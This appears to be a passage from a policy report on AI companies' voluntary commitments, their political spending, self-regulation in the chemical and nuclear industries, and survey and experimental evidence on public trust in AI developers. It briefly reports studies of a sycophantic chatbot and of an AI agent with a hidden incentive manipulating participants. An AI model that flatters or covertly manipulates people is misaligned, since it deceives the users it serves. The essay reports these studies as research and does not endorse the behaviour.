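Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) called Anthropic an outlier in the industry for backing regulation. Its support suggests some sincerity because it involves a moderate sacrifice. The money is a small part of that sacrifice, since Campaign Legal Center puts the company's value at close to $1 trillion, of which $40 million is 0.004%. Antagonising an administration that dislikes state AI laws is a more serious risk. However, Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so the law required little new work from it and more from less careful rivals. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has accused it of stoking fear to get rules that suit it. A company can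 both believe in a rule and profit from it, and observers can't tell the two motives apart from its lobbying alone. Support for a rule that would hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

Campaign Legal Center objects to the spending on both sides, arguing that a handful of companies and investors are setting the terms of the debate and drowning out members of the public who cannot afford to spend as much. Anthropic justified its first donation by pointing to the "vast resources" already going to opponents of regulation. That is a fair reason for one company to spend, but it leaves the public watching two groups of AI executives argue over how they should be regulated.

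The spending achieved less than either side hoped. By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, Democrats did well across the country, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

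### Why a sincere company might still fall short

Defenders of the companies say critics underestimate the pressure of competition, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. If they are right, a company that breaks a promise may be sincere but in a bad position.

A company that blames competition for weakening a promise should welcome a law that binds its rivals too, since the law would remove that pressure, but such companies do not always do so. They may object to a badly drafted bill, and some critics of SB 1047 had no stake in the industry. But a company that opposes every serious attempt to bind its competitors can no longer credibly blame competition. Anthropic does better by this standard than OpenAI, Google or Meta, though it too asked California to weaken SB 1047.

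Defenders also point out that early pledges can shape later law even if the companies had mixed motives, as the voluntary safety frameworks did in California and New York. Wagner worried that pledges would replace laws, but the frameworks suggest that they can also serve as a basis for them. The companies still influence the result, because a law modelled on what they already do is unlikely to require much more.

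### How two other industries policed themselves

The chemical industry tried self-regulation after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. From 1989 the main US trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on pollution and safety. Companies reported on their own progress. For years the association did not require outside checks, and it did not expel members that fell short.

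Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so they had data on both members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what was expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to take part. After the programme began, members did not clean up faster than non-members, and they appear to have improved more slowly.

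In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method and reached a harsher conclusion. They compared members' plants with similar non-member plants and estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. King and Lenox's explanation, which fits the example of the two AI companies, is that heavy polluters joined because membership improved their image and cost them little more than it cost clean companies. The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

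After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear plant operators set up a stricter system, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

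The sanctions could reach a company's top executives. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant for years, then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management. The chief executive and president left soon afterwards. The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the belief within the industry that another serious accident anywhere could finish it.

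Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, but the federal regulator was also tightening its supervision, so how much the institute contributed is unclear. Neither the institute's peer inspectors nor the regulator caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

AI companies have some of the same incentives, since a disaster caused by one developer's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But the nuclear institute was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, and no US agency has comparable power over AI models. Most nuclear operators also sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. OpenAI could hardly let Google's engineers inspect its training methods without giving away trade secrets. AI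 developers would probably need inspectors from outside the industry, and an insurer or government that acted on the inspectors' grades.

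## What public trust in AI developers depends on

Most people will never read an inspector's report on an AI company, but they still have to decide whether to rely on its products and believe its promises. The White House expected the 2023 commitments to help companies earn the public's trust. Surveys since then have found little such trust in wealthy countries, and experiments suggest that announcing safeguards doesn't reliably increase it.

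### How much trust there is

People may trust an AI system but not the company that made it, and they may doubt that their government can regulate either. The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers the first two attitudes. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which paid for part of the work. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

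Three American polls from 2026 included questions about companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, which also included questions about the government as a regulator. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) draws on a yearly survey with Bentley University. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Morning Consult, 2026) gives net trust, the share of people who trust an organisation minus the share who do not.

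| Survey | What people were asked to trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | AI systems | 46% willing to trust them |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | Big technology companies, to develop and use AI in the public's best interests | High confidence: 30% in advanced economies, 55% in emerging ones |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, 25% some, 59% little or none |
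| Gallup, US | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% trust them a lot or some |
| Morning Consult, US | AI companies, to use AI responsibly | Net trust of −14 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | The US government, to regulate AI effectively | 5% have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, 20% some, 67% little or none |

The American results differ less than they seem to. Gallup counts people who answer "some" as trusting. If Pew did the same, its figure for companies would be 33% instead of 8%, not far from Gallup's 27%. Gallup's question also covers every business that uses AI, so a respondent might have been thinking of a bank's chatbot rather than OpenAI. Gillespie and colleagues describe 64% of people in advanced economies as confident in big technology companies, but more than half of them chose "moderate confidence".

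Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) shows that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies in February 2026, the same share as in August 2024. Most of the companies that published safety frameworks for the Seoul deadline did so between those dates. If the frameworks affected public opinion, the effect was too small to show up in the surveys or something else cancelled it. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government as a regulator rose from 62% to 67%.

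Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), based on a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults, reports that trust in businesses' use of AI rose to 31%, from 21% in 2023. It then slipped to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults also became much more worried about jobs that year, which is one possible reason, but the survey cannot show why their trust fell.

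Low trust has not kept people from using AI. Pew found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although it changed the wording of the question. YouGov polled 1,287 American adults in December 2025 and concluded that greater exposure to AI had not led to greater trust. A company therefore cannot gauge public trust by counting its users.

### Differences between countries and uses

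In the Melbourne study, 39% of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. Trust was highest in Nigeria, at 79%, and was between 25% and 28% in Finland and Japan. Confidence in big technology companies followed a similar pattern. More than 90% of people in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in them, compared with 46% in New Zealand.

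The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell three percentage points worldwide from the previous year. Trust was about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap was wider for AI companies. Jones attributes the rise in Chinese trust to tight control of information, so a high score there may be weak evidence of how companies behave.

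Trust also depends on a company's nationality. The German report on the same survey, Edelman (2026), puts Germans' trust in companies from their own country at 63% and in foreign companies at 34%. The gap was similar among Canadians (75% and 44%) but much smaller among Brazilians (60% and 53%). The question was not about AI, but the best-known AI developers are American or Chinese, and people elsewhere may distrust them partly for being foreign, which no safety commitment would change.

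Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI companies. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

Trust also depends on what the AI is used for. In the Melbourne study, 52% of people were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 44% for generative AI tools and 42% for AI in human resources. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people see a direct benefit in better diagnoses and already trust doctors. The developer of a diagnostic tool may therefore benefit from the reputation of the hospital that uses it, an advantage it would not have when selling recruitment software.

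### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed an influential account of how trust forms in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It rests on three judgements:

- **Ability:** does the other party have the skills for the task in question?
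- **Benevolence:** does it care about the person relying on it, apart from any profit it makes?
- **Integrity:** does it follow principles that this person finds acceptable?

Some people are more inclined to trust than others, whoever they are dealing with, and everyone needs more trust when the stakes are higher. After taking the risk, people revise their three judgements based on how things turn out.

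A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans might think the developer very able because its system finds tumours that doctors miss. But higher accuracy would not settle any doubts the patient had about the company's benevolence, such as whether it would report a fault that could cost it sales, or about its integrity, such as whether it would keep its promise not to train other products on the scans.

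People seem to doubt the safety and ethics of AI systems, and the motives of the people in charge, more than the systems' ability. In the Melbourne study, 65% of people thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought them safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, about half thought the systems helpful and only a third thought them safe. Those questions were about systems, but *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests, which is a doubt about benevolence.

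A voluntary commitment could help with these doubts, but not all at once. By signing a pledge, a company says which principles it follows. The pledge becomes evidence of integrity only when the company has followed those principles for a while, preferably when doing so was inconvenient. It is evidence of benevolence if the company gives something up for other people's sake, as Microsoft did when it stopped selling emotion recognition. Commitments have least to do with ability, although test results published under one could show how good a company is at making its models safe.

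People also have to know about a pledge for it to affect their trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Probably few of them had heard of the Seoul commitments.

### What the correlations can and cannot show

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to see which attitudes best predict trust in AI systems. The strongest predictor by far combined the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with the belief that institutions such as technology companies, governments and universities will use AI in the public's interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, where a number further from zero means a stronger link. Expecting benefits from AI came next, at 0.23, followed by knowledge of AI at 0.11 and worry about its risks at −0.08.

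The researchers call these factors "drivers" of trust, but they measured everything in a single survey, which cannot show whether better safeguards would make people more trusting. The influence could run the other way, since someone who likes using a chatbot may conclude from the experience that the law must be adequate. The strongest predictor, confidence that companies will use AI well, is already a kind of trust, so it overlaps with what it is supposed to explain.

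People also say that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if safeguards were in place. Across eight safeguards, an average of 83% of respondents said this. Agreement was highest for a right to keep one's data out of the system (86%) and lowest for assurance by an independent third party (74%). However, it is easy to agree that a safeguard would help, and people do not always predict their own reactions well.

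### Experiments on self-regulation, audits and labels

An experiment avoids these problems by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies had authority, and whether the rules were national or international.

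Participants preferred government authority to self-regulation, but only by about three percentage points. Their preference for safety over innovation was roughly four times as large. Participants in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authority, those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Participants wanted governments in charge of AI in policing and warfare, but did not clearly want this for AI in the workplace.

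The experiment measured which rules people wanted, not how much they would trust a company operating under them. People who trusted technology firms were about as likely to support regulation as people who did not, so a company that won the public's trust through its pledges might still face the same demand for laws.

Experiments on labels come closer to measuring the effect of an audit, but their results conflict. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They found that a label certifying that an AI system had passed an audit significantly increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially where the stakes were high. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect, although participants who trusted the institution behind the seal also trusted the system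 more. This correlation is weaker evidence than the main result, because people who trust institutions may be more trusting in general.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier studies that also disagree. Seals increased trust in online shops, but at least two other experiments found no effect from labels. One proposed explanation is a tipping point, where a label increases trust in a system people would otherwise doubt but not in one that already seems reliable. Describing safeguards in words may not work much better. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest gave groups of citizens different information about a government AI project, such as that it complied with the law or that a person would check its decisions. They present their results as evidence of the limits of such messages.

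The 2026 White House accord does not require companies that sign it to name their auditors, which weakens it as a means of winning trust if the issuer of a seal matters as much as Wischnewski and colleagues' results suggest. People do seem to want outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for such audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessments and even to government testing. But the "independent expert" in a poll is an ideal figure, whereas a real auditor is a particular person or firm paid by a client.

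### Admitting a fault

Companies may fear that reporting their own failures will reduce trust in them. Two experiments tested what happens when people learn about a flaw in a chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes one of them, in which 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. One group saw no label. The others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects of sycophancy.

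The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. At 0.18, a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot's morality less than a random person who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The warnings also had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people.

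A more serious flaw reduced trust more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI agent with a hidden incentive tried to manipulate participants, and an interface pointed out its tactics to some of them. Those participants rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 in the group without the interface. The difference is 0.84 standard deviations, which means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the warned person would be the less trusting one about 72% of the time.

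Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups during the study. Both groups met the manipulative agent, so some of this decline might have come from taking part in a study about AI. If the effect is real, one company's misconduct also reduces trust in its competitors, which gives them a reason to want it held to its promises.

Neither experiment involved a developer disclosing the bad news itself. People might give a company some credit for integrity if it did, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it published cases of its agents misbehaving. They might equally remember the incidents but not that the company reported them.

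### Breaking a promise

Most experiments on broken promises involve robots and other automated systems. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of this work, describes a 2020 study by Albayram and colleagues in which a system made a mistake, then told some users "I promise to do better next time" and others that it could not do better. The promise raised trust more at first, but trust fell substantially when the system failed again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure.

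On this evidence, a company would do better not to make a promise it doubts it can keep. But the comparison with AI developers is loose, because a robot that drops an object twice has failed in ability, while a company that abandons a safety policy raises doubts about its integrity. None of these experiments tested how people react when a company breaks a safety pledge. The review also notes that none of the studies it covers tested a system that promised to improve and then did, so they cannot show how much trust a kept promise earns.

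Research on people suggests that deception makes trust harder to repair. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, in *Promises and Lies* (2006), had participants repeatedly decide whether to pass money to a partner who might keep it. Trust recovered from selfish behaviour once the partner had behaved well for several rounds. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a new promise. This may be a reason for a company to announce that it is dropping a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, rather than let outsiders discover it.

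### Whether more trust is the right aim

Gillespie and colleagues treat low trust as a challenge to overcome, because people who trust AI are more likely to accept and use it. Onora O'Neill would object that greater trust is good only if the AI and its developer deserve it.

A policy can raise trust without helping people judge which companies deserve it. Suppose company A deserves trust, company B does not, and 40% of the public trusts each. Both companies then either sign the same pledge or undergo a strict audit with published results.

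| | Trust A | Trust B | Average trust | Average share who judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| After the shared pledge | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| After the published audit | 60% | 15% | 37.5% | 72.5% |

The audit lowers average trust but leaves far more people with an accurate opinion. The pledge misleads as many people about B as it helps to judge A correctly, though a government that wanted more trust would prefer it.

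Labels carry a similar risk. In Wischnewski and colleagues' experiment, participants most wanted seals for formal verification, which were also the seals they understood least. A company could exploit this by advertising an impressive-sounding check of a minor feature, and customers might assume it covered the whole product. If the product then failed, the label might make their disappointment worse.

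People do not always recognise a trustworthy system, as *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) notes. They judge by signs they can observe, and they can see little of a developer's most careful work, such as securing its model weights.

Onora O'Neill doubts that publishing more information would increase trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that a flood of information can make deception easier. A 200-page safety report may be perfectly open and still be useless to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child. That parent needs someone competent to read it and explain it honestly. Public trust in developers would then depend partly on trust in auditors, journalists and regulators, but two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

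### Staff, business customers and governments

Evidence about better-informed audiences is much more limited. AI developers may trust their systems for reasons that outsiders do not share. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels for AI, in which one developer described having no problem with trust because "I'm the person who decides what kind of model to use". This is confidence in something the developer controls, which is not what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust. The resignations at Google and OpenAI show that some employees stopped trusting their leaders, but protests and departures cannot show how common this was.

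Employees trust AI at work about as much as the general public does. In the Melbourne study, 53% were willing to rely on it for their jobs. Of the 27% who never used it at work, only 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said they had no need for it or did not find it helpful. These employees answered as users. The executives who decide which developer to buy from may care more about price, security and whether the supplier will stay in business.

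*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Lassiter and Fleischmann, who interviewed AI auditing professionals in the United States and found that they worry about trust in their own work. Auditors use many different methods, and users know much less than auditors and developers do. Both can leave users less trusting than before. The study's recommendations include monitoring the auditors.

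Governments are customers of AI developers as well as their regulators. Critics of Anthropic's other decisions approved of its limits on using its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon treated the same limits as a reason to distrust the company. This disagreement shows why the model of trust defines integrity as following principles that the trusting party accepts.
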